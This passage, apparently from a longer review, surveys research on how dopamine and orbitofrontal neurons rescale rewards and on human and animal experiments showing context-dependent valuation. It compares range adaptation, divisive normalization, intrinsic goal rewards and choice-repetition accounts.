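Let d(R) be the density of midpoints around R. Schütt and colleagues maximize a measure of how precisely the spikes identify each reward, averaged over all rewards. Part of the solution is that each curve should be steep where rewards are common. What remains is to maximize

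∫ p(R) log[d(R) g(R)] dR

while keeping the average number of spikes, which is proportional to ∫ d(R) g(R) (1 − P(R)) dR, within a budget. A small increase in the product d(R) g(R) improves the first integral by p(R) / (d(R) g(R)) per unit and uses 1 − P(R) spikes per unit. In the best code, the gain in precision per spike must be the same everywhere, since otherwise moving spikes from one part of the scale to another would help. Therefore

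d(R) g(R) ∝ p(R) / (1 − P(R))

The budget fixes only the product, so the brain could use more neurons or a higher gain. Schütt and colleagues describe the choice with a number α between 0 and 1:

d(R) ∝ p(R) × (1 − P(R))^(α − 1)

and, for the gain,

g(R) ∝ (1 − P(R))^(−α)

With α = 1, the midpoints sit at evenly spaced percentiles, like the thresholds in Robson's model, and every neuron fires the same number of spikes on average. A neuron at the 90th percentile responds strongly to a tenth of rewards and one at the median to half of them, so the neuron at the 90th percentile has five times the gain. With α = 0.673, the value that best fits the mouse data, it has about three times the gain, but relative to how common the rewards are, there are 1.7 times as many neurons at the 90th percentile as at the median.

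### Mouse and monkey neurons against the model

The mouse recordings came from an earlier experiment by Eshel and colleagues. Five mice received drops of seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, without having to do anything for them. Schütt and colleagues analysed 39 dopamine neurons and found each one's *threshold*, the reward at which it fired at its resting rate and so signalled no error.

Neurons with higher thresholds had higher gains, as the model predicts, with a correlation of 0.64. This is a fair test, because Schütt and colleagues chose α from the midpoints alone and fitted only the average gain. The correlation doesn't follow from the definitions either. If two neurons have the same midpoint, the one with the higher gain reaches its resting rate at a smaller reward, which would tend to make the correlation negative. Still, the correlation accounts for only about 40% of the variation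 in gain.

The model predicts the shape of the curves less well. It correctly predicts that neurons with higher thresholds have gentler slopes, but the correlation between threshold and slope is weaker in the mice (−0.55) than in the model (−0.92). Nearly all the measured curves are also shallower than the model predicts. Schütt and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that noise in a neuron's inputs shifts its curve from trial to trial, which makes the average curve look flatter than the curve on any single trial.

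Other comparisons between the neurons and the model are inconclusive. The neurons' average midpoint was 5.96 microlitres, compared with 5.36 in the model and an average reward of 5.21, but with only 39 neurons these differences could easily be due to chance. The model's thresholds also depend on the resting rate, for which the paper gives two estimates, 10.08 and 7.63 spikes per second. Both are higher than usual for dopamine neurons, partly because the analysis shifted each neuron's responses upwards to avoid negative rates.

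Recordings from two monkeys suggest that the code changes when the rewards do. The monkeys saw cues that promised 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 millilitres of juice. After one cue, the three amounts were equally likely, and after the other, the middle amount came 11 times out of 15. The model predicts steeper responses after the second cue because its rewards are more concentrated, and 31 of 40 neurons showed this. In the model, 39 of 40 did, and the average difference in slope was 2.6 times as large as in the monkeys. Schütt and colleagues had fitted the model to these slopes, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the model than the rise in gain in mice.

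Both cues had the same lowest and highest reward. A signal that adapted only to those two values would have had the same slope after each cue, so strict range adaptation can't explain the result. Dividing by the standard deviation could explain it, because that would make responses to the concentrated rewards about 60% steeper. The experiment therefore shows that the neurons respond to how often each reward occurs, but not that they use the code Schütt and colleagues derived.

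### The same burst for a tenfold range

The best-known evidence that dopamine neurons rescale rewards comes from Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz (2005), in *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons*. They trained a monkey with three pictures, each followed by either juice or nothing, with equal probability. The amount of juice was 0.05 millilitres for the first picture, 0.15 for the second and 0.5 for the third. When the juice came, the 57 recorded neurons responded almost identically to all three amounts, although the largest was ten times the smallest. When juice came without any picture, however, 43 of 55 neurons responded more to 0.5 millilitres than to 0.05.

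In a second monkey, the same 0.15 millilitres raised firing when the alternative was 0.05 and lowered it when the alternative was 0.5. Subtracting the expected reward would be enough to produce this effect, but producing the identical bursts after the three pictures also requires dividing by the spread of the possible rewards. With two equally likely outcomes, the range is always twice the standard deviation, so this experiment can't show whether the neurons divide by the range or the standard deviation.

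The monkey still valued a large drop more than a small one. The neurons' responses to the pictures increased with the average amount of juice to come, as did the monkey's licking while it waited. Dividing prediction errors by the standard deviation, unlike rescaling the rewards themselves, changes how far the stored value moves after each outcome but not the value it settles at. For the picture that promises 0 or 0.5 millilitres, the correct stored value is 0.25. At that value, the errors are +0.25 and −0.25, which become +1 and −1 after the division. They still cancel out, so the stored value stays at 0.25 on average.

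This holds only if the division treats good and bad surprises alike and the learner subtracts the correct stored value before dividing. In the canteen and harbour restaurant example, the channel rescaled the reward itself, so the learner ended up with the wrong value.

The neurons also adapted quickly, using the right scale within the two seconds between picture and juice even though the pictures alternated unpredictably. Schütt and colleagues propose rules by which each neuron could learn its place on the scale, much like Robson's moving thresholds, but they simulated those rules over 20,000 rewards, and such slow learning can't explain a change within two seconds. The monkey's brain must have stored something about the spread of rewards for each picture, and a learner would need that kind of information to undo the rescaling.

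### Adaptation in the neurons that represent offers

Rescaling values could affect choices, even though rescaling errors need not. When a monkey chooses between juices, some neurons in its orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, respond to the value of one of the juices on offer. Padoa-Schioppa found in 2009 that these "offer value" cells adapt to the range of values available. Their firing rates rise almost linearly with value, and the slope halves when the range doubles.

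Later studies found less complete adaptation. Kobayashi, Pinto de Carvalho and Schultz (2010), in *Adaptation of Reward Sensitivity in Orbitofrontal Neurons*, kept the average amount of juice constant and doubled its standard deviation. Of 149 responses that reflected value, 38 changed slope significantly (34% in one monkey and 13% in the other). Some of the rest may have changed too little to detect. Adaptation was stronger when the spread of rewards changed less often, so these neurons seem to need more time than Tobler's dopamine neurons. Conen and Padoa-Schioppa (2019), in *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex*, found that neurons adapted only partly to both the lowest and the highest value. In people, *BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation* found similar changes with brain scans, which measure blood flow instead of spikes.

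Adaptation would distort choices if the brain simply compared firing rates. Suppose a monkey chooses between 0 to 2 drops of apple juice and 0 to 5 drops of water, and the neurons for each drink use their full range of firing rates. One drop of apple juice then produces half the maximum rate, as do 2.5 drops of water. If the experimenters now offer up to 10 drops of water, half the maximum corresponds to 5 drops. The monkey would then demand twice as much water for the same drop of apple juice, and experimenters could produce any exchange rate they liked by changing the range of amounts on offer.

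Rustichini, Conen and colleagues tested this in 220 sessions (*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, 2017). Halfway through each session, they doubled or halved the range of one of the juices. If the monkeys had compared uncorrected firing rates, the exchange rate between the juices should have differed by a factor of about 2 between the two halves. The average factor was 1.006, indistinguishable from no change. The brain must correct for the adaptation somewhere between these neurons and the choice.

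Rustichini and colleagues propose that the correction happens in the connections between the offer value cells and the cells that compare the offers. If the range of water amounts on offer doubles and the offer value cells for water become half as sensitive, their connections would become twice as strong. Rustichini and colleagues inferred this correction from the choices and did not observe it in the connections.

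### Why adapt and then undo it?

Adaptation is useful even though a later step corrects for it, because it strengthens the signal before the neurons add noise.

Suppose two groups of neurons represent offers worth 3 and 2. If they are well adapted to the range of offers, they fire 30 and 20 spikes on average. Spike counts vary randomly by about the square root of their average, so the difference of 10 has a standard deviation of about 7, and the brain picks the better offer 92% of the time. If the neurons were set for a range five times as wide, they would fire only 6 and 4 spikes. The difference of 2 would have a standard deviation of about 3, and the brain would pick the better offer only 74% of the time. Stronger connections can't fix this, because they amplify the noise along with the signal.

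Rustichini and colleagues prove that, for neurons with linear responses in a simple model of choice, full adaptation maximizes average reward. The model also predicts that choices should become less consistent as the range of values grows, because the same neurons must then represent a wider range. Across 164 sessions, consistency did fall as the range grew (correlation −0.41 in one monkey and −0.26 in the other). Zimmermann, Glimcher and Louie (2018), in *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior*, likewise found that monkeys' choices were more sensitive to value when recent rewards had varied less.

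The straight lines are not ideal. In nearly all of these sessions, every choice between the two juices included a single drop of at least one of them. If one drop of juice A is worth two drops of B, the monkey only needs to know whether it is being offered more than two drops of B. The best response for the neurons that represent B is therefore a single step at two drops, much like Rayo and Becker's step at the attainable level. The 447 recorded responses were instead close to straight lines. They also did not follow the percentile ranks of the offers, although responses that did would have carried the most information.

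The monkeys lost little from this. They chose the less valuable offer on 8.7% of trials, mostly when the two were close in value. On a scale where perfect choices lose 0 and random choices lose 1, they lost 0.05. When Rustichini and colleagues simulated choices half as sensitive to value, the loss rose to 0.15, and with a tenth of the sensitivity it was 0.55. The true loss without adaptation is unknown because nobody can switch the adaptation off. Rustichini and colleagues also suggest that straight-line responses have an advantage. The response of the neurons for one juice need not depend on which other juice is on offer or how much of it there is, which prevents circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

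Rustichini and colleagues point out that if the connections changed more slowly than the neurons, the correction would lag and choices would be biased for a while after each change of range. They think this could explain some framing and anchoring effects in people, in which irrelevant wording or an irrelevant number shifts a judgment.

The experiment also gave the brain the information it needed for the correction, because each offer specified a juice and an amount, and the monkeys chose between the same two juices throughout. They never faced a transfer test. A brain could rescale its neurons' output correctly for the current range and still have stored a misleading value under an earlier one.

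### More than one number

The 39 mouse neurons had different thresholds, so the same reward raised the firing of some and lowered the firing of others. The dopamine signal therefore varied between neurons, rather than being the single number described so far. Dabney and colleagues applied *distributional reinforcement learning* to these recordings in 2020. According to this theory, the differences let the brain learn about the whole distribution of possible rewards.

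Each neuron would have its own balance between good and bad surprises. If an option gives 0 or 10 with equal probability, a neuron that weights good and bad surprises equally settles on a prediction of 5. One that weights good surprises three times as much settles at 7.5, and one that weights bad surprises three times as much settles at 2.5. For an option that always gives 5, all three settle at 5. The optimistic prediction would be an error on its own, but combined with the pessimistic one it distinguishes the gamble from the sure thing, which a learner that stores only the average can't do.

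In the mice, neurons with higher thresholds responded more strongly to good surprises relative to bad ones, with a correlation of 0.83. Schütt and colleagues show that their code also predicts this. A neuron with a high gain rests near the bottom of its S-shaped curve, where the curve is getting steeper, so an increase in reward changes its firing more than a decrease does. Two other theories can also produce the pattern, so the correlation doesn't establish that the brain learns a distribution. Distributional reinforcement learning can explain the rise in gain only with an addition, which Schütt and colleagues supply.

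The neurons may also differ in which features of a situation their errors relate to. Lee, Sagiv and colleagues (2024), in *A feature-specific prediction error model explains dopaminergic heterogeneity*, model a brain that predicts reward by adding up contributions from many features, such as the animal's position or what it sees. Each dopamine neuron receives an error for its own share of the features. The model's neurons therefore respond differently to sights and movements but similarly to the reward itself, as recordings from mice had shown.

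Schultz (2013) reports that a reward after 16 seconds is worth about 75% less to a monkey than the same reward after 2 seconds, and that dopamine responses to the cue fall in a similar way. One neuron's response therefore can't distinguish a small reward soon from a large one later. Suppose the response halves with each second of delay. It is then the same for 2 drops now and 8 drops after two seconds. A second neuron, whose response falls by only 10% per second, gives 2 and about 6.5, so the two responses together can separate size from delay. Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, found that these neurons in mice differ both in how steeply their responses fall with delay and in how sensitive they are to reward size. From less than half a second of the neurons' activity after a cue, they could compute a map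 of how much reward was likely and when. The predicted timing also correlated with the mice's behavior while they waited.

Many different neurons together can therefore carry much more information than the limits on each one suggest. How much of that information affects the learned values depends on how the neurons are connected. If a cell in the striatum receives a blend of dopamine from many neurons, it gets only something like their average, which loses the differences between them.

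### From spikes to values

A recording can show that a neuron's firing varies with value, but not that the animal uses that firing to choose. Experiments that interfere with the neurons come closer to showing that it does. When Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, switched off part of the orbitofrontal cortex, the mice's exchange rates between juices changed erratically and their choices became less consistent. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed both this region and a connected part of the striatum for similar decisions. These results show that the region matters for choice, but not that it contributes a scale of value, which *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* treats as one theory of the region. Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory at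 Washington University in St. Louis says that where and how the brain compares values is still debated.

Researchers also have no independent measure of what the juice is worth. They infer its value from the animal's choices and then look for neurons whose activity matches that value. Good agreement shows that the neurons and the choices follow the same scale, but that scale could be a poor measure of what the juice does for the animal's health.

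These experiments also cannot show what an animal would pursue in an unfamiliar situation, because most of the animals had practised a single task for weeks or months. A researcher who recorded only from the critic in the CoinRun agent would have wrongly predicted where the agent would stop.

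## Learning experiments: people and animals value options relative to their context

Psychologists have given many people transfer tests, which the monkeys that chose between apple juice and water never faced. In the learning phase, participants repeatedly choose between abstract symbols that pay different amounts. The symbols appear in fixed pairs or trios, each of which is a context. The transfer test then mixes symbols from different contexts. Participants usually don't see the results of their choices during this test, so they have to rely on what they have already learned.

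People make consistent mistakes in this test. Range adaptation predicts most of them, but so do two other explanations that don't require a limited reward channel.

### Ten cents against a euro

In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues, 2018), 60 people chose between the symbols in each of four pairs. One pair could win them 1 euro and another 0.10 euros. The other two pairs could lose them the same amounts. In each pair, one symbol led to the win or loss 75% of the time and the other 25%, and otherwise nothing happened. The pairs came up in mixed order, and nobody told the participants that they were fixed.

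The critical choice in the transfer test is between a symbol that pays 0.10 euros 75% of the time, which was the better one in its pair, and a symbol that pays 1 euro 25% of the time, which was the worse one in its pair. The 10-cent symbol is worth 0.075 euros on average and the 1-euro symbol 0.25 euros. Under full range adaptation, the best outcome in each pair counts as 1 and the worst as 0. The learned values then settle at 0.75 for the 10-cent symbol and 0.25 for the 1-euro symbol, so the learner prefers the less valuable symbol.

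The table gives the values for some of the eight symbols. The last column, for a learner that adapts halfway, is the average of the two columns before it.

| Symbol | Real average | Full adaptation | Half adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% chance of winning 1 euro | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 25% chance of winning 1 euro | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% chance of winning 0.10 euros | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
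| 25% chance of winning 0.10 euros | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 25% chance of losing 0.10 euros | −0.025 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

Across test pairings with all the other symbols, participants chose the symbol with a 75% chance of winning 0.10 euros 71% of the time, and the one with a 25% chance of winning 1 euro 41% of the time. They also preferred the 75% chance of 0.10 euros when these two symbols appeared together. They even chose the 25% chance of losing 0.10 euros more often than the 25% chance of winning 0.10 euros.

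Bavard and colleagues compared several models of these choices. The best one used a mixed signal,

w × (rescaled reward) + (1 − w) × (real reward)

where w is 0 for a learner that doesn't adapt and 1 for one that adapts fully. On average, w was about 0.5. Full adaptation would have made people indifferent between the better symbols of all four pairs, but their preferences still partly followed the real amounts. Partial adaptation is nevertheless enough to cause the mistake. The 10-cent symbol comes out ahead of the 1-euro symbol whenever w is above about 0.26.

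A simpler explanation, that the second 10 cents is worth less to people than the first, accounts for only some of these choices. If winning a euro feels less than three times as good as winning 10 cents, a 75% chance of 10 cents is the more attractive option even without rescaling. But a fixed curve like this can't explain why anyone would prefer a possible loss to a possible win. The experiment also suggests that people rescale the amounts while learning, not while choosing. If they stored the real amounts and rescaled them only when they chose, they would have had correct values to use in the transfer test, and a model that worked this way fitted worse.

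### What adaptation gains

The same rescaling helps people learn about small rewards. Suppose a learner's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and it picks the better of the two 1-euro symbols, whose stored values are 0.5 apart, 88% of the time. Without rescaling, it will pick the better of the two 10-cent symbols, whose values are 0.05 apart, only 55% of the time. After full adaptation, both pairs are 0.5 apart and the learner does equally well on each. Bavard and colleagues' participants did only 5 to 10 percentage points better with euros than with 10-cent coins.

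People who adapted more learned the 10-cent pairs better but chose correctly less often in the transfer test. Differences in w accounted for 19% of the variation in learning those pairs and 42% of the variation in correct test choices.

Adaptation also seems to depend on what people know about the task. It was stronger in the experiment where participants sometimes saw what the other symbol would have paid. It took time to develop, since a model without adaptation fitted the first half of a session better and a model with full adaptation fitted the second half better. Participants who could say afterwards how the symbols had been grouped tended to have adapted more, although the relationship was weak. Bavard and colleagues conclude that people actively form a representation of each context. They rule out slow habituation to recent outcomes because the contexts alternated too quickly.

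### Dividing by the range or by the sum

Range adaptation is one of two leading formulas for how context changes a reward. It turns a reward R into

(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards in the context. *Divisive normalization*, which researchers borrowed from work on vision, divides the reward by the sum of the rewards on offer:

R / (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_n)

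Both make a 10-cent win look larger when the alternative is nothing, so many experiments can't distinguish them. They differ when the number of options changes, because adding a middling option increases the sum but not the range.

Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, used this difference in eight experiments with a total of 500 people. In the main version, participants learned about pairs worth 14 and 50 points or 14 and 86, and about trios worth 14, 32 and 50 or 14, 50 and 86. The actual payments varied by a few points around these averages, and participants saw what every option paid. The formulas give the following values:

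| Option | Others in its context | Range adaptation | Divisive normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 14 and 32 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 14 and 86 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 86 | 14 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 86 | 14 and 50 | 1 | 0.57 |

Participants chose the best options from trios slightly more often than the best options from pairs, which neither formula predicts. Divisive normalization predicts that people would value the best option in a trio much less than the best option in a pair. It even predicts that they would prefer a 50 from a pair to an 86 from a trio. Participants also valued the 50 that had appeared alongside an 86 less than the 50s that had been the best in their contexts, as range adaptation predicts. When participants rated each option from 0 to 100, their ratings implied almost the same order as their choices, so the distortion is unlikely to be only a habit of clicking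 on certain symbols.

Adaptation was again partial. Participants chose the 86s more often than the 50s that had been the best in their own contexts, although full range adaptation would value them equally, at 1.

The range formula also mispredicted how people valued the middle options. It gives an option worth 50 a value of 0.5 when the other options are worth 14 and 86, but people valued it almost as little as the 14. To fit this, Bavard and Palminteri raised the rescaled reward to a power, which averaged about 3 across participants. This lowers 0.5 to about 0.13 and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, but it doesn't explain why people valued the middle option so little.

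Bavard and Palminteri then tested whether people undervalued middle options because they rarely chose them. In two experiments with 200 people, the best option in some trios was visible but unavailable on half or three quarters of the trials, so participants often had to settle for the middle one. They later valued these middle options much more highly than equally good ones in trios where the best option was always available. Bavard and Palminteri suggest that people pay more attention to a reward they receive than to one they pass up. Full range adaptation can't explain the result, because both kinds of trio had the same range.

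Divisive normalization may still apply to choices where people don't need to learn the options' value from experience. Most of the evidence for it comes from choices like these, between snacks or lotteries that people can see or read about.

### Eleven countries, starlings and locusts

*Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* (Anlló, Bavard and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment with 561 people in Argentina, Chile, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, Morocco, Russia and the United States. "WEIRD" refers to the Western, educated and industrialized populations that most psychologists study. This time the rewards were 1 and 10 points, so the critical choice was between a 75% chance of 1 point, worth 0.75 on average, and a 25% chance of 10 points, worth 2.5. Participants picked the better option only 33% of the time. They did worse than chance in every country, and the differences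 between countries were not statistically significant.

To check whether participants had simply disliked risk, Anlló and colleagues offered them the same gambles with the odds and amounts written out. Participants now picked the 25% chance of 10 points 60% of the time. Attitudes to risk in these described gambles did differ between countries.

Anlló and colleagues call the bias a hardcoded feature of human cognition. Their study had about 51 people per country, with an average age of 24, so it could have missed moderate differences between countries, or differences between age groups. Even if the bias is universal, it might come from similar goals or habits that people everywhere form in this task, rather than from a limit in the brain's reward circuits. Language models also show the same bias.

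Other animals also carry values from one situation into another. Pompilio, Kacelnik and Behmer found in 2006 that locusts preferred a food they had learned about while hungry to an equally good one they had learned about while better fed. Starlings can likewise come to prefer a longer wait for food over a shorter one if they were hungrier when they learned about the longer wait. The context in these experiments was the animal's own hunger, not the other options. Food benefits a hungry animal more than a full one, so each reward signal may have been accurate when the animal received it. The animal makes a mistake only when it later compares the two stored values without allowing for how hungry it was when it learned each one.

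### A reward for picking the best option

Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, offer a different explanation. They propose that people in these experiments set themselves the goal of picking the best option on the screen, and that reaching this goal is rewarding in itself. The signal they learn from is

w × g + (1 − w) × r

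where r is the reward from the experimenter, on a scale where the largest is 1, and g is 1 if the chosen option turned out to be the best one available and 0 if it did not. Someone who orders chocolate ice cream and then notices that the shop also has pistachio, which she likes even more, enjoys the chocolate less because she has failed to get the best flavour.

In Bavard and colleagues' 2018 experiment, this is mathematically the same as the mixed signal that fitted best. Each pair had only two possible outcomes, so rescaling a reward to 0 or 1 gives the same result as checking whether it was the best available. The half-adapted values in the first table therefore fit equally well with a person who rewards herself for good choices or one whose reward channel rescales.

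The two explanations make different predictions when there are three options. A goal signal gives nothing for a middle option, however close it comes to the best, so people should value it almost as little as the worst. They should also value an option worth 86 more than one worth 50 that was the best in its context, because part of the signal is the real reward. Bavard and Palminteri found both effects. Molinaro and Collins reproduced them in simulations without adding an exponent, but they lacked the data to fit the model to individual participants.

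They did fit both models to three earlier data sets. The largest came from an experiment that Bavard and Palminteri published with Rustichini in 2021. Another, from Gold and colleagues, included people with schizophrenia. The table shows the estimated share of participants whom each model described best. Other models best described the remaining participants.

| Data | Participants | Goal reward | Range adaptation |
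|---|---|---|---|
| Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri | 800 | 34% | 19% |
| Bavard and colleagues | 60 | 45% | 52% |
| Gold and colleagues | 75 | 50% | 39% |
| Molinaro and Collins | 50 | 83% | 9% |

The first three comparisons are not decisive. Range adaptation did slightly better on the 2018 data, even though simulations of the goal model matched those participants' behavior more closely. Even in the largest data set, the goal model best described only about a third of the participants.

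The last row is from an experiment that Molinaro and Collins designed to distinguish between the two explanations. Participants learned about two trios, each with options worth 14, 50 and 86 points, and saw some pairs as well as the full trios. In one trio, the middle option was paired with the 14-point option twenty times, so it was often the best available. In the other, the middle option was paired with the 86-point option twenty times, so it was never the best available. Participants saw the points for every option shown and had equal opportunities to learn what the two middle options were worth.

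When participants chose between the two middle options, 76% of the time they picked the one that had often been the best. They rated it at 56 points on average and the other at 39, although both were worth 50. Molinaro and Collins found the same pattern in a second sample of 55 people. If people adapted to the range of the whole trio, they should have valued the two options equally.

Range adaptation could explain this if each display counts as its own context. The favoured option would then score 1 whenever it appeared with the 14, and the other would score 0 whenever it appeared with the 86. To make this explanation less likely, Molinaro and Collins ran another version in which the third option and its payment stayed visible even when participants couldn't select it. The preference remained. However, participants must also have chosen the favoured option far more often during learning,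 so the experiment can't rule out that they preferred it because they were used to choosing it.

### Fifty times against thirty

Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, argue that this habit accounts for most of the bias. They recruited 351 people for nine new tasks and reanalysed data from 350 people in earlier experiments. In their model, people learn the real values without rescaling them, but each choice also strengthens a tendency to make the same choice again. This tendency, b, changes in much the same way as a learned value. When someone chooses an option,

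b ← b + η(1 − b)

and the b of each option she passed over in that context changes to

b ← b + η(0 − b)

where η sets how fast the habit forms. The reward doesn't appear in either rule. When she makes a choice, she compares the options by the sum of b and the learned value.

The model can reproduce the choice of 10 cents over a euro. Suppose a participant picks the better symbol in every pair 80% of the time, and her habit strengths have come to match how often she picks each symbol. The 10-cent symbol then totals 0.075 + 0.8 = 0.875, and the 1-euro symbol totals 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45.

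The most direct test compared two equally good options. In the main version of the first task, option A paid off 70% of the time and its rival B 50%, while option C also paid off 70% of the time but its rival D only 20%. Participants saw each pair 30 times. They chose C more often than A during the learning phase, because the difference between C and D is easier to learn than the difference between A and B. In the transfer test, 73% of the 94 participants across three similar versions preferred C to A. A learner that stores how much better each option is than its rival would also prefer C.

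In another task, Wagner and colleagues showed participants A with B 50 times and C with D 30 times. D now gave a reward 40% of the time, so C was still paired with the worse option. But participants had more opportunities to choose A, and 71% of the 49 participants preferred A to C.

The repetition model can produce both results. Suppose η is 0.03, b starts at zero, and people choose A on 75% of its displays and C on 85%. After 30 displays of each, b averages 0.45 for A and 0.51 for C, so people lean towards C. If A has been displayed 50 times and C still only 30, A's average is 0.59, so they lean towards A.

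The extra displays also gave participants more evidence that A was good. Someone who starts with no expectation of reward and learns slowly, with α at 0.05, will have a stored value of about 0.65 for A after 50 displays and 0.55 for C after 30, so she will prefer A even without a habit. A model with ordinary learning and no habit fitted the data from this task much worse, which is evidence against this explanation. A stronger test would give people equal information about A and C but make them choose A more often.

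Range adaptation predicted choices poorly in two further tasks, in which one trio of options gave about 70, 60 and 50 points and the other about 70, 40 and 10. Full adaptation gives the two 70s nearly the same value because each is at the top of its range, but about three quarters of the participants preferred the one from the wider trio. Repetition explains this preference, because participants had chosen that option more often during learning. The goal account also explains it, because the points varied enough for the 60 to beat the 70 about one time in eight, so choosing the 70 in the narrow trio sometimes failed to achieve the goal.

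The repetition model gave the best fit in 12 of the 15 data sets, including the 2018 experiment with euros and 10-cent coins, and came second in the other three. The goal model fitted better than the repetition model in one of the two tasks with the 70s. In the 2018 data, whenever participants preferred an option that could lose money over one that could win money, they had chosen the losing option more often during learning.

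This last result doesn't show that choosing an option often causes people to prefer it. People often choose options because they value them, so an option whose value they overestimate will also have been chosen often. To reduce this problem, Wagner and colleagues compared options that were equally good, or equally good relative to their rivals, and the frequency of past choices still predicted preference. But a participant can still remember two equally good options as having different values.

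### Where the three accounts disagree

The table compares the accounts on the main findings. For range adaptation, it assumes the standard formula unless it says otherwise.

| Finding | Range adaptation | Goal reward | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 75% chance of 0.10 euros beats a 25% chance of 1 euro | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An 86 beats a 50 that was the best in its context | Only if adaptation is partial | Yes | Yes |
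| People value middle options almost as little as the worst | Only with an added power | Yes | Yes |
| People value two equal middle options differently | Only if each display is its own context | Yes | Probably, but Wagner and colleagues did not test it |
| An option shown 50 times beats an equal one shown 30 times | No | No | Yes |
| A 75% chance of 1 point beats a 25% chance of 10 points | Yes | Yes | Depends on how points compare with habits |

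The last row matters because Anlló and colleagues found this result in eleven countries. In the repetition model, b can't rise above 1. With rewards counted in points and the same 80% accuracy as before, the 1-point option has a total of 0.75 + 0.8 = 1.55 and the 10-point option has 2.5 + 0.2 = 2.7, so the model picks the better option, unlike the participants. If all rewards are first divided by 10, the totals are 0.875 and 0.45, and the model makes the participants' mistake. This division is the same in every context, so it isn't adaptation to context, but the model needs some such assumption about how large a habit is compared with a point.

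This may explain a disagreement between the two research groups. Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri had added a habit to a model of their own 1-point and 10-point data and found that habit alone couldn't account for the choices. Wagner and colleagues reply that the learned values in that model ranged from 0 to about 7.5, while the habit could only reach 1. The earlier model also updated the habit only for the chosen option. Wagner and colleagues did not refit those data, so the question is still open.

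People's ratings are also hard to explain with the repetition model, which adds habit only when a person chooses and doesn't change the learned value. People gave higher ratings to options they had chosen more often, even when the options were equally good (a correlation of 0.43). Repetition may also change what people believe an option is worth, but the model doesn't include that effect.

The strongest evidence that repetition isn't the whole explanation comes from *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative* (Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos, 2025), in which 98 people learned the values of three options and reported them before choosing between them. The context had already distorted the reported values. A tendency to repeat earlier choices among these options can't explain this, because people hadn't yet made any. The goal account also has difficulty explaining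 it, unless people were silently picking a favourite as they learned.

A detail in Wagner and colleagues' reanalysis supports the same conclusion. They included Bavard and Palminteri's experiments in which the best option was sometimes unavailable. Their model fitted these data better when choosing the middle option on those trials did not strengthen the habit. If making a choice were enough to strengthen the habit, those choices should have strengthened it too.

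The accounts are compatible, and Molinaro and Collins, like Wagner and colleagues, accept that several mechanisms may operate together. But the difference matters to a researcher who wants to know what a person has learned to value. In the range adaptation and goal accounts, the stored value itself changes. In the repetition account, the stored value is accurate but the choice is still wrong, much as the CoinRun agent's moves departed from its own estimates.

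### Does a tighter limit make the bias stronger?

None of the experiments so far varied capacity, so none can show that limited capacity causes the bias. Their signals also didn't need much capacity. For example, the 2018 experiment had only five possible outcomes, from losing 1 euro to winning 1 euro. Telling them apart takes at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fully adapted signal with two levels. People can tell 10 cents from a euro, so if a limit is responsible, it must affect how they store or use the amounts, not how they perceive them.

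Giving people something else to remember can tighten such a limit. Holper, Van Brussel and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Value Normalization in the Prefrontal Cortex Is Reduced by Memory Load*, did this while people chose between a sure amount of money and a gamble. The gamble stayed the same for a block of trials and served as the context. It was, for example, an even chance of 15 or 45 Swiss francs, or a riskier one of 10 or 50. Light sensors on the forehead measured blood flow in the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead involved in planning and memory. The region's response rose more steeply with the sure amount when the gamble was less risky, so it had adapted to the narrower spread.

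Some of the 41 participants could see the gamble throughout, and the others had to remember it. The responses of the second group rose less steeply. In a second study, 23 people also had to keep a sequence in mind, either four zeros or a mixture of digits and letters such as "8 B 5 G". The harder sequence weakened adaptation in a similar way.

Adapting takes some capacity because the brain has to keep track of the context, and Holper and colleagues' results suggest that load interferes with this tracking. A heavier load may therefore weaken adaptation, even if adaptation is how the brain copes with scarce capacity. This fits Bavard and colleagues' finding that people who understood the structure of the task adapted more. However, Holper and colleagues' samples were small, and their participants read about the gambles instead of learning from rewards. Divisive normalization also described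 these responses best, although it failed in Bavard and Palminteri's learning experiments. We therefore can't assume that load would have the same effect on learned values.

The goal account also predicts that load will weaken the bias if people use working memory, the short-term store for what they are thinking about, to keep the goal in mind. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that researchers know little about how working memory supports rewards people set for themselves.

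Time pressure, by contrast, seems to make people repeat their choices more. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* measures the complexity of people's choice rules by how much information their actions carry about the situation. Always pressing the same button is a rule of 0 bits, while pressing a different button in each of four equally common situations is a rule of 2 bits. When people had less time, they used simpler rules and earned less. They also relied more on their past choices, especially those with the simplest rules.

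This is direct evidence that a limit can change choices, but the limit affects the step from situation to action, not the reward channel. A person in a hurry might choose a familiar option while still knowing that another gives more reward. If Wagner and colleagues are right, a limit of this kind could cause some of the mistakes in transfer tests.

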